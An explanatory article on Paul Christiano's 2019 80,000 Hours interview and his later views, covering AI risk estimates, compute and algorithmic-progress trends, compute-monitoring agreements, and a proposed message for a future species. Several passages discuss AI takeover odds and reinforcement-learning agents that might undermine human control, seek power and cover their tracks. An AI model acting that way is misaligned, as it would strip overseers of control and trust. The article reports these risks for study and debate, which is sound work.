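# Paul Christiano's second 80,000 Hours interview (2019): AI risk, computing power, messages to the future, and carbon dioxide

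## The interview and Christiano's view of AI risk in 2019

On 5 August 2019 the 80,000 Hours Podcast released its 62nd episode, in which its host, Robert Wiblin, interviewed Paul Christiano, a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, for about two hours. 80,000 Hours advises people on how to do good with their careers, and its podcast at the time consisted of long interviews on problems it considers pressing. Christiano had a doctorate in theoretical computer science from the University of California, Berkeley, and worked on alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its users or developers want.

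Christiano's first interview, episode 44, came out in October 2018. It was recorded over two sessions and ran to almost four hours, the longest interview that 80,000 Hours (2018) had made. His second ranged more widely, and the transcript, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), covers AI, messages for a future species, stuffy meeting rooms, food supplements and the ethics of selling shares. Wiblin and Christiano also spent 40 minutes on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Wiblin thought that discussion was "more or less a trainwreck", so he cut it and posted it separately as an audio file.

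Both speakers take for granted longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter greatly in deciding what to do now. They also assume the idea of existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's value. Christiano worked on alignment because he thought AI systems that don't do what people want were one of the main ways to spoil the long-term future, though over the previous year he had come to see this as a somewhat smaller share of the whole problem.

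### What an AI has to know

Christiano said that six years earlier he had reasoned badly about a lot of things. In particular, he had mistakenly believed that an AI must understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. If a powerful system acts on humanity's behalf for ages, a small error in its idea of the good could last just as long.

Given that belief, someone must either settle a large part of moral philosophy before switching the machine on, or work out what the writer Wei Dai calls metaphilosophy, the process by which people arrive at truth in philosophy, and build that process into the machine. Christiano had grown pessimistic about any plan that depends on hard philosophical commitments of this kind.

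By 2019 Christiano thought it enough for an AI to respect people's short-term preferences well, so that people keep the ability to notice mistakes and correct course. Such a system needs to understand what it means for people to stay in control and informed, but it does not need a theory of the good. Its builders would make as few ethical commitments as they can, and people would keep debating values much as they do now.

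He gave two reasons for the change. First, any approach with a hope of working already has to rely heavily on human correction for technical reasons, so a builder may as well rely on it for the philosophy too. Second, he had become more optimistic that this would work. He considered an extreme case in which space colonisation begins six minutes after the AI is started. Even then, he thought, the AI would not need to know what people want done with the universe. It could put humanity somewhere safe, start colonising, and later act on whatever people conclude.

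The AI must still understand what it means to protect humanity and let it mature in the way people would want, which is already a substantial ethical notion. Humans are left to deliberate about what they ought to want. Christiano doubts that all careful thinkers would converge on one moral truth, and he called it a really hard problem to say what good deliberation looks like. He ranked that problem as probably the top long-term priority after alignment. The plan also assumes that people can correct a system far more capable than they are, the assumption that worries him most today.

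### The odds, and whether people would hold back

Christiano gave two figures for how AI might turn out, and they answer different questions. His overall estimate was a chance of about 10% that people would fail at alignment and lose the majority of the future's value. (On AXRP (2021), an AI safety podcast, he later put the loss from a complete failure of alignment at close to 100%.)

Christiano gave the other figure, which is conditional, when a listener asked why he expected things might go well without a technical solution. His favoured outcome was a theory, worked out on paper before very powerful systems exist, of how to train an AI that does what people want. Without one, developers can still improvise: they try methods, test their systems on exotic cases, and keep what survives. Even if that also went badly and the systems failed in more and more catastrophic ways, he put the chance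 that everything would turn out fine at more than one in three, because people might see the danger, reach a rough consensus about it and hold back.

The two figures are consistent if he saw roughly a 15% chance that theory and trial and error would both fail, though he never gave that number. If people escape a little over a third of the time in that case, they fail a little under two-thirds of the time, which makes the overall chance of failure about 10%. The 15% would be lower if some of the failures happened in other ways, for instance because developers trusted tests that missed the problem.

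The drastic restraint he had in mind would require people to put off deploying AI in general until they had become much smarter or much better at coordinating, perhaps with the help of more limited AI. He had little sympathy for those who find it obvious that nobody would walk into razor blades, and not much more for those who say humanity can't coordinate on anything. He said he didn't know, and that people at both extremes seemed about as ignorant of the facts as he was.

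Wiblin pointed out that developers will disagree about how safe the technology is, and that the one who thinks it safest, who is probably wrong, is also the one most likely to deploy it. Christiano answered that a lot depends on the warnings developers get. Agreement is easier if systems that would fail in the long run also cause trouble in the short run, and harder if they work well for years before going wrong. He added that if progress requires enormous computing clusters, only a few developers need to agree.

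Voluntary restraint by a single developer would be weak evidence either way. Christiano's one-in-three estimate was for a world where every other method had plainly failed, so a mild response to a less serious situation couldn't refute it. A temporary voluntary pause by one company would count slightly against the more pessimistic camp, but his argument depends on nearly all developers waiting for as long as it takes.

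By 2026 Christiano expected slowing down to have very large downsides, partly because of an obstacle he did not raise in 2019. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast (Patel, 2026), he said that security at the leading laboratories is too weak. A developer that built a very powerful system and held it back would have a good chance of losing the system, or the techniques behind it, to a leak or theft. On this account, holding back gains little time unless the developer can also keep its work secret. He also doubts that the developers' governance is mature enough to notice when things start going wrong.

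### The disagreement with Pushmeet Kohli

A few episodes earlier, Wiblin had interviewed Pushmeet Kohli, who worked on AI robustness and reliability at DeepMind. In Wiblin's summary, Kohli thought that alignment problems arise throughout machine learning, which blurs the line between safety research and other research. Better capabilities help safety, and more reliable systems are more capable. Kohli saw much of the task as communicating our wishes faithfully to a machine, a harder version of communicating with another person. He was optimistic that researchers would fix the problems as they went along.

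Christiano, who had only skimmed the transcript, agreed with much of this. He too saw a tight link between making AI capable and getting it to do what people want, and he thought it more likely than not that people would find a good solution. But he distinguished work that mainly changes when things become possible from work that changes the direction in which the technology develops. If every kind of AI research increased by one unit, everything would just arrive sooner, so almost by definition the average piece of AI work does nothing to change the direction.

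Christiano also distinguished between an AI that misunderstands people and one that understands them but isn't trying to help. An assistant that books the wrong flight because it misread the request has the first fault. He took that fault seriously, but saw it as a problem of capability that companies must solve anyway to sell their products. An AI with the second fault could predict quite well what its user wants and still pursue something else, so better communication wouldn't fix it. Commercial pressure alone may not fix it either, because such a system may earn money for years before it does any harm.

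Christiano (2026) makes this more concrete in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He points out that developers now train AI agents by reinforcement learning to get as much reward as possible. In theory that could lead agents to undermine human control, seek power and cover their tracks, and he writes that recent public incidents suggest the danger is more than theoretical. If he is right, the problem is the kind he was worried about. However, he and Kohli were close on methods. Christiano was keen on work that Kohli's group was doing, such as adversarial training, in which an opponent looks for situations where a system would fail catastrophically and developers train the system on those. The opponent won't think of everything, which is one reason he also wanted verification, meaning proofs about how a system behaves. He and Kohli disagreed about how selective researchers should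 be in choosing problems, and Christiano thought being selective mattered a lot.

Wiblin then asked about speeding up the whole field, safety and capabilities together, by 20%. Christiano thought this would be roughly neutral for the long term. Everything would happen earlier, and the side effects, such as changes in how much computing hardware exists or what political changes have happened by the time powerful AI arrives, are hard to judge as good or bad. The clear benefit was to people and animals alive over the next hundred years. So someone who couldn't yet get a job in alignment could reasonably take an ordinary AI job to build up skill. He imagined a field with twice as many people, half of whom really cared about the long term, and preferred it to the existing one even though it would leave less time to work on alignment. Wiblin worried that such people would forget why they had joined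 the field, and Christiano granted the point.

Christiano's 2019 argument was about speeding up the whole field in proportion, and it holds only in that case. He now expects that AI able to do all AI research by itself could produce more algorithmic progress (better methods that reach the same performance with less computation) in six months than the field has made in nearly a decade. According to Patel's summary, he wants laboratories to pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets. These views don't strictly contradict his 2019 answer, but that answer is not a reliable guide to his view of the present race.

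### Threats and very bad futures

An s-risk is a risk of suffering, or other things of negative value, on an astronomical scale. These risks were a small part of Christiano's concern. His best guess was that a universe optimised for good would be about as good as one optimised for bad would be bad, and that people are far more likely to aim for good.

He made the comparison precise with a gamble. Suppose the best possible future has value G, the worst has value −B, and an empty universe has value zero. A gamble with probability P of the best future and 1 − P of the worst is then as good as an empty universe when P × G = (1 − P) × B, or B/G = P/(1 − P). If P is 50%, the worst future is as bad as the best is good, and if P is 99%, it is 99 times as bad as the best is good. Christiano put between a third and a half of his credence on P being 50% or very near it, and most of the remainder on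 somewhat higher values. He also put some on views in which the ratio is enormous, which would dominate the calculation even at low probabilities.

Many people feel that the worst thing that can happen to a person outweighs the best. This feeling may have evolved in response to the range of good and bad things that could happen to our ancestors, in which case it might be a poor guide to how great joy and suffering could be in a very different future. Or the asymmetry may be a real part of what people value. Christiano could imagine changing his mind with more thought.

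Christiano thought moral error was unlikely to lead to such a future, because the error would have to get what is good almost exactly backwards. He thought a more likely cause was a threat that someone makes to get their way and then carries out. He put the chance of significant harm from such threats at around 1%, and called his estimate of the harm unstable. In his view, a world with many competing powers might be twice as bad in this respect as a world with few.

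Wiblin described a proposed defence in which someone who dreads suffering also comes to dread something harmless that doesn't exist, such as flying horses. If flying horses take fewer resources to create than suffering, an extortionist will threaten to create those instead, and carrying out the threat hurts nobody. Christiano first thought this sounded crazy, but he had warmed to it after a researcher submitted a version to a prize he was running. He suggested a variant in which anyone who can prove that their threat would have worked receives what it would have won them, without having to make it. He wasn't sure either scheme would work, and he expected more from preventing situations where people threaten each other.

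### Christiano since 2019

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, he explained that he left largely to do more conceptual and theoretical work. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and later joined the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. He is now a senior technical adviser at its successor. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, appointed him to its board and to its Safety and Security Committee. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. In his government post, he recuses himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

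Christiano now considers the risk higher and much nearer. In his September statement, he put the risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three, warning that these were subjective figures not based on a precise model. His 2019 estimate of 10% was for a slightly different outcome, since an AI could take control without destroying most of the future's value, but that estimate had no time limit.

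By November he was more pessimistic. He told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover within a year looked more like 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if developers went at full speed. He gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year unless developers slowed down. That month he also gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reported that Christiano told the audience an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano called a takeover within three years something like a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, gives the period for the coin flip as the next year or so, but the quotation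 itself gives no period, so three years is the safer reading. Wilkins also quotes Christiano as giving a "maybe 20 percent" chance within a year of a broader event that includes people harmed by collateral damage.

These figures still reflect the restraint argument of 2019. Christiano's odds at full speed are much worse than his overall odds, so he must expect somebody to slow down. His confidence in a technical fix has weakened more than his confidence in restraint. In 2019 he thought a good solution was more likely than not. By Patel's summary, he now thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and that the hope is for AI systems to find the answer while they are rapidly improving themselves.

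Wilkins asks why someone who believes this would sit on the board of a company building the technology. In his statement, Christiano answers that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to bring the risk down to an acceptable level, but that OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion. He thinks developers can do a lot alone, including slowing down, but reaching an acceptable level of risk would take coordination within and between countries. He asks outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify themselves.

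## Computing power and the time left until advanced AI

Wiblin and Christiano also discussed how fast AI was advancing. They started from *AI and compute*, an OpenAI blog post of 16 May 2018 about training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. OpenAI's researchers estimated this number for well-known systems. Where they could, they counted the operations a model performs on each training example. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the length of the training run and a guess at the share of the chips' capacity in use. They aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

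They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, growing about 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind published in October 2017. (AI Impacts, a research group, quotes an early version of the post that gave 3.5 months.) A 300,000-fold increase is about 18 doublings, which take a little over five years at 3.4 months each. Wiblin's figure of six years is roughly the time from 2012 to the blog post. Under Moore's law, by which computing power doubles about every two years, compute would have grown only sevenfold.

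### Why the same finding moves people in opposite directions

Wiblin asked whether this meant faster progress ahead. Christiano answered that it depends on how you had been making your forecast.

People who judge by eye how quickly AI is advancing should now expect advanced AI later, because part of the progress they saw came from growth in compute that can't last. Suppose one of them thinks that AI advanced by 12 units in the last six years and has 40 units to go. At two units a year, she expects to wait 20 years. She then learns that half of the progress came from compute, at one unit for every tenfold increase, and that developers can afford only another thousandfold increase. Compute can therefore add only three more units. The other 37 have to come from better ideas, at one unit a year, so her estimate rises to 37 years.

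Other people start from an estimate of how much compute human-level AI needs. Suppose one of them thinks it takes a training run of 10^30 operations, and the largest run so far took about 10^23. He had assumed that compute would follow Moore's law and take about 46 years to grow ten-million-fold. He then learns that it has been growing roughly tenfold a year. Even if growth falls back to the Moore's law rate after another thousandfold increase, the first thousandfold takes three years and the rest about 27, so his estimate drops to about 30 years.

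Christiano found it very hard to judge progress by looking at what AI systems can do, since nobody knows how impressive it is to beat people at Go or to classify images. But he also called the methods for estimating the necessary compute sketchy. They rest on analogies with evolution or the human brain, or on extrapolating training times. He mentioned that the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had made such estimates. Someone who relied on estimates like these would have learned from the 2018 post that developers were in fact putting in the money and the engineering.

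The researcher Ben Garfinkel had taken a pessimistic view of the trend because it would soon have to stop. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post from the same debate, discusses what happens if compute passes the level of the brain before then. One possible milestone, from Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), is a project with enough compute to run a human brain for 18 years. By the post's estimate, the trend would comfortably pass that point before it ended.

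### How much growth was left

Christiano guessed that compute might grow another 1,000-fold, or perhaps 10,000-fold. He didn't say where the numbers came from, but figures in the OpenAI post give the same range. At the time, the hardware for the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars, and the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on computer hardware. A developer willing to spend 1% of that, or $10 billion, could buy roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as much hardware.

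Testing the guess requires a figure for AlphaGo Zero, which OpenAI plotted on a graph without printing the number. OpenAI did print a figure for AlexNet of 0.0054 to 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Multiplying AlexNet's figure by 300,000 gives about 1.4 to 1.5 × 10^23 operations for AlphaGo Zero. Christiano's guess therefore allowed for runs of between 1.5 × 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^27 operations.

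The largest known training run so far, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. That is about 3,400 times as many as AlphaGo Zero used, which is near the middle of Christiano's range.

| | Operations | Multiple of AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 1.45 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10^26 | under 700 |
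| Christiano's lower guess | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1,000 |
| Grok 4, the largest known run | 5 × 10^26 | 3,400 |
| Christiano's upper guess | 1.5 × 10^27 | 10,000 |
| The 3.4-month doubling, continued to October 2026 | 5 × 10^32 | 4 billion |

If the old doubling time had held, the largest training run of 2026 would have used about a million times as much computing power as Grok 4. The trend had already broken by the time Christiano spoke. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, a forum post from 2021, shows less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, compared with around ten in the previous three years. AlphaGo Zero was unusually large for its time, which made the trend look steeper before it and flatter after it.

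Growth then resumed at a lower rate. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If both rates hold, the share of new chips used by the largest runs will about double each year, so growth has to slow at some point, as Christiano said. But Epoch AI expects it to continue through 2030, which would put the largest runs far above his upper figure. His estimate was about right for the seven years since the interview, but probably too low if he meant it as a ceiling.

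Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations each. Many took far fewer, and outsiders have usually guessed too high. So some of the strongest models in the world used less than 700 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, below even Christiano's lower figure. Since Kaplan says only "most", Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

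### Compute against ideas

Christiano didn't expect compute or ideas alone to hold AI back, since more of either helps. He asked how much algorithmic progress it takes to replace a given amount of compute. Ideas are a poor substitute if a year of hard thinking lets developers match last year's best model with 10% less compute, and a good one if it lets them match it with a sixth of the compute.

Christiano hoped that ideas would be a poor substitute for computing power, partly because anyone building very powerful AI would then need a sizeable share of the world's computing power, which would keep the number of competitors small. Others could see who was competing, and the developers could talk to each other and would have a realistic chance of monitoring and enforcing an agreement. This was one reason he hoped for restraint.

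He also considered what happens once AI does the research. If clever thinking alone can drive progress, automating it could make progress very fast. People would have less time between when alignment problems become obvious and when failing to solve them is catastrophic. Hardware progress would speed up too, but he expected a steadier effect because the industry needs a lot of capital and experimentation and has long lags.

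This gave Christiano one reason to welcome faster AI progress in 2019. If developers already use all the computing power they can get, later progress has to wait for more chips. If they hold back until AI can obviously replace a lot of human labour, they will then increase spending sharply all at once, causing a burst of progress.

The evidence since then mostly suggests that ideas are a good substitute for compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that took 5 × 10^26 operations in 2025 would take about 8 × 10^25 a year later, which agrees well with what Anthropic disclosed. The sixfold gain is also slightly larger than the fivefold annual growth in compute.

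Epoch AI nevertheless describes AI progress as dominated by scale, whereas Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has dominated. Some figures in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, support his view. They compare OpenAI models on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training, and on a capability index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on the index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than any of them but scores only 137. The difference came from reinforcement learning on reasoning, which raised o3's score more than better pretraining raised GPT-4.5's. This training also takes compute, so the comparison doesn't completely separate algorithmic progress from compute.

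### Who could build powerful AI

Christiano pictured a few large competitors, and the distribution of AI chips matches that picture. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that Google DeepMind and Meta's superintelligence laboratory used perhaps another 15%. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. The largest data centers are also hard to hide, because they draw around a gigawatt of power and take about two years to build. Epoch AI tracks them with satellite images and building permits.

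But a single training run needs only a small part of this. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish their methods, on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster big enough to use them. Vladimir Nesov replied with a guess that Anthropic may have trained one line of its Opus models with the equivalent of about 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million. If Nesov is right, a cluster less than 2% of that size is enough to train a model that was recently near the frontier.

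Nesov thinks it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. He guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods need about a third as much compute, so matching it would still take 10^26. That seems a fair reply for this year, but if efficiency improves sixfold each year, the same model would need under 2 × 10^25 operations a year later and about 3 × 10^24 the year after that, so inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller clusters. Fixed legal thresholds have the same problem. As 机器之心 notes, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, and Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25.

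Finding the methods takes far more compute than using them. Epoch AI concluded from press reports that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. Kaplan likewise calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. So the number of leaders may well stay small, as Christiano hoped, while more groups become able to copy them. This makes the leaders' secrets more valuable, which helps explain why Christiano now worries so much about their security.

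Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, make the problem harder. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which another open-weight model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Training such models still takes a large cluster, which the companies that release them have. Because the lag is so short, an agreement that leaves out those companies will delay dangerous abilities by only a few months.

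### Whether research speeds up once AI does it

Suppose researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the thinking instantaneous and nothing else changes, research goes only twice as fast. This is the basic argument that compute will hold back automated research. The counterargument is that a better researcher also picks better experiments and finds ways to run them with less compute, so the waiting time shrinks too.

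The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also warns that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative because publishing it could help competitors move faster. That concern is weak evidence that ideas matter, since Anthropic would have little to protect if competitors needed more chips to use its methods.

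A doubling is consistent with both views, because even the simple model above allows it. Christiano now thinks full automation could speed up progress almost twentyfold, fitting nearly a decade of progress into six months. That is much closer to the world he hoped to avoid in 2019 than to the one he wanted.

### Board games, mathematics and scale

Wiblin asked whether the algorithms of 2019 might be enough for general AI, given another decade or two of growth in computing power. Christiano called it a real possibility. He had little sympathy for people who thought it was obviously true, or for people who were sure that important discoveries were still missing. He thought enough scale would almost certainly work eventually, but the scale needed might be far beyond what is physically possible.

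Developers never ran that experiment cleanly, because they kept changing their methods as they scaled up. AlphaGo Zero had already used reinforcement learning before 2019, but applying it to the reasoning of large language models was a real change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models. So scaling went further than the sceptics expected, but new ideas contributed some of the progress.

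Christiano also discussed Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find intellectually hard, such as chess, have often been easier for machines than tasks people find effortless, such as looking at a scene and picking up an object. He attributed this to how much of the brain's computing power people bring to each task. Someone consciously manipulating symbols in their head would be lucky to manage 100 steps a second, while the brain does vastly more computation unconsciously. Evolution has tuned the visual system to use its share of that computation very well, but our ancestors were under no pressure to be good at board games. Christiano's best guess was that if evolution had selected for skill at board games, much smaller animals would play them much better than we do.

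Christiano saw Go as a complication because beating people at it by brute-force search takes a lot of computation, even compared with what the visual system does. Perhaps good players have learned to use some of the visual system to judge positions. Mathematicians may do something similar, building up intuitions and abstractions that let them use more of the brain. This would explain why mathematics was harder to automate than board games, even though the two can feel similar to a person. Christiano cautioned that this was an after-the-fact story.

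AI has since succeeded in mathematics too. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 11 days under one researcher. In November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, for over a century one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. These results fit Christiano's view that mathematics needed more computation than games but nothing different in kind. Another explanation, less favourable to his view, is that a computer can check a formal proof just as it can check who won a game, so a system can practise on its own and learn from the result. In that respect mathematics was more like a board game than he suggested.

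### Christiano's forecasts

Christiano underestimated how soon an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. In February 2022 he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects more sudden progress, published forecasts side by side. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold standard by 2025, and a 4% chance that it would solve the contest's hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold standard by solving five of the six problems, but neither solved the sixth, which was the hardest.

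Christiano gave 8% to the gold medal, which happened, and 4% to the other event, which didn't. Both men thought the gold medal unlikely. Yudkowsky was closer, but only by a factor of two, which is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's general picture.

Christiano gave no dates for advanced AI in the 2019 interview. In October 2023 he told Patel that there was a 15% chance by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040, of AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a vast structure around a star that captures most of its energy. People often quote these figures as his timelines for human-level AI, which is a less demanding standard. In November 2026 he estimated about a one in three chance of superintelligence, a similar level of ability, within a year unless developers slow down. That is about twice the chance he gave in 2023 for such AI by 2030.

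## A message for a civilisation that comes after us

Wiblin and Christiano also discussed what could be saved if something other than AI killed everybody. In his blog post *Sending a message to the future*, Christiano (2018) had proposed leaving carefully chosen information for whatever intelligent species might evolve on Earth next.

Christiano imagined a catastrophe that kills every animal larger than a lizard. The lizards would still have hundreds of millions of years before photosynthesis began to fail, and he thought it more likely than not that their descendants would eventually travel to space.

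Christiano thought humans could have discovered such a message at least a century ago. The senders would have known far more about technology than the readers, and would have lived through their civilisation's whole course up to its extinction. Wiblin compared it to sending as much text as you like to people in 1600 or 1700. You would leave out how to build nuclear weapons, but include the game theory of deterrence and whatever social science has learned about keeping the peace. Christiano suggested including a design for a really good windmill. He also wanted to warn the readers about AI alignment, so that some of them could start working on the problem early.

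### What the message would be worth

Christiano repeated his estimate in a follow-up post, *Could we send a message to the distant future?* He guessed that, if all went well, about $10 million might reduce the badness of extinction by 1/300. The estimate covers only extinction from causes other than AI, because an AI that destroyed humanity might well keep control of the planet.

The benefit is a product of five factors:

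S × I × F × U × G

S is the chance that the extinction spares animals such as lizards, I is the chance that intelligence evolves again, F is the chance that the new civilisation finds the message, and U is the chance that it understands the message. G is how much the message then improves that civilisation's chance of a good future.

Christiano was doubtful about S. He thought that if humans died out now, they would probably take most of the ecosystem with them, though an engineered disease might kill all humans and leave other things alive. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs was 10 to 15 kilometres across, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Apkallu Initiative* (2018), and some lizards and small mammals survived it. But humans live almost everywhere and can store food, so only an unusually thorough catastrophe would kill them all. He also thought extinction was much less likely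 than humanity surviving but heading in the wrong direction.

Wiblin recalled G as one percentage point. To reach 1/300, the other four factors must then multiply to about a third, which takes an average of 76% each. That is hard to reconcile with Christiano's target of anything above 25% for F. Since he wrote "if all went well", he may have meant that 1/300 applies only if the successors find and understand the message. In that case the estimate must still be multiplied by F and U, which lowers it to 1/2,400 if F is 25% and, for illustration, U is 50%.

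By the time of the interview, Christiano had talked to people about storage and landmarks, and he thought $100 million was a more realistic price, which makes the project ten times less cost-effective. At the original price, $3 billion would achieve the equivalent of removing all extinction risk from causes other than AI, if further spending were equally effective. At the new price, this would take $30 billion, or $240 billion if the project's benefit is 1/2,400 of removing that risk.

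He also said that almost any way of addressing AI risk was probably better, partly because his own skills lay there. If the chance of extinction from other causes is 1%, then even at 1/300 the message saves one part in 30,000 of the future's expected value. Christiano put the chance of losing most of the future through AI at about 10%, so $100 million spent on AI risk would do as much good if it cut that risk by one part in 3,000.

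Christiano expected most of the money to go on the landmark. Wiblin thought deciding what to say and making it intelligible would be harder. Christiano replied that millions of dollars would still pay a few people to work on the contents for years. They could also take the project's odd assumptions for granted, because the message would be wasted anyway if those assumptions were false.

### Whether intelligence would evolve again

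*Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity's Data on the Moon* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) cites an estimate that complex plants and animals have about 600 million years left. As the Sun brightens, carbon dioxide in the air falls until plants can't survive. By the same estimate, all life ends in about a billion years, after the oceans evaporate, though a later estimate is that the climate will suit humans for 1.3 billion years. Trotta (2022) puts the end of life on Earth at about 5 billion years, but animals such as lizards couldn't live through most of that time.

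Turchin and Denkenberger expect a new non-human civilisation to appear after about 100 million years, roughly the time primates might take to evolve again from rodents. It could appear much sooner if chimpanzees survived, but most things that kill all humans would probably kill chimpanzees too.

Earth's history is weak evidence about how likely intelligence is to evolve again within 600 million years. The last common ancestor of lizards and humans lived about 320 million years ago, which makes 600 million years look like plenty of time. But as the physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983, intelligent observers can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved in time, so they would see such a history even if it were extremely rare.

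Carter's model assumes that evolution must pass several "hard steps", each of which would usually take much longer than the planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, the steps are evenly spaced on average, and the time left after the last one is about as long as the gap between steps. Life on Earth is about 4 billion years old. If Earth stays habitable for another 600 million years, the model suggests about seven hard steps, and if it stays habitable for another 1.3 billion, the model suggests three.

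Lizards have already passed most of these steps, including the origin of life and of complex cells. Their chances depend on whether the last step came before or after their ancestors split from ours. If it was something like a complex brain, lizards already have it, and the rest may follow in the time available. If it was language or the ability to build technology, they have yet to take it, and a step that takes 10 billion years on average has about a 6% chance of happening within 600 million. Someone who finds the two cases equally likely should therefore put I at just over 50% at most, which is about the low end of Christiano's guess.

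Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright criticised the model in 2025. They argued that there may be no hard steps, and that humans appeared when they did because the environment, especially the level of oxygen, had only recently become suitable. If they are right, the lizards would be more likely to develop a civilisation, because they would inherit an atmosphere that already suits large, active animals.

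*Fermi paradox of human past, and corresponding x-risks*, a forum post, argues the opposite, because only one of the millions of species on Earth has created technology. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first species to do so spreads over the planet almost at once by evolutionary standards and will always find itself alone. The dinosaurs are better evidence, since they lived for over 150 million years without leaving any sign of technology. Evolution also needn't repeat itself after a catastrophe. Salon (2025) points out that for a while after most of the dinosaurs died, the top carnivores were giant flightless birds, which mammals later replaced.

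### Being found

Christiano began his first post sure that leaving a lasting landmark would be easy, but found that almost nothing works. In the follow-up, he credited Dan Kane with explaining the actual difficulty to him. He asked whether someone could, for $10 million to $100 million, store 100 megabytes for 500 million years so that a civilisation as advanced as humanity in 1900 would have more than a 25% chance of finding it.

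A large, hard rock wouldn't work because the land surface changes too much over 500 million years. Mountain ranges rise and wear away in much less time than that, and sediment covers low ground. Even at the slow rate of one metre every million years, erosion would remove 500 metres of rock. The best places are cratons, old and stable pieces of continent, some of which contain rock 3 to 4 billion years old.

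Christiano and Jess Riedel suggested burying about 100 full messages and 10,000 to 100,000 cheap maps showing where they are. Each full message would contain detailed maps to all the others, so the successors would need to find only one. If the maps' chances of being found were independent, 100,000 maps would need only about a 1 in 350,000 chance each to give a 25% chance that at least one is found. But the chances aren't independent, because the same geology threatens all the maps. A map is also useless if the continents have moved, though Christiano hoped that places near each other would at least keep their relative positions.

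In the interview, Christiano called Jan Kulveit's idea probably the leading proposal. Kulveit suggested burying magnetic blocks as beacons at the Kursk Magnetic Anomaly in Russia, with the message in a deep mine nearby. The anomaly lies on a craton and is so strong that people noticed it in 1773. It marks one of the largest iron deposits in the world, so an industrial civilisation would have a reason to survey the area and dig.

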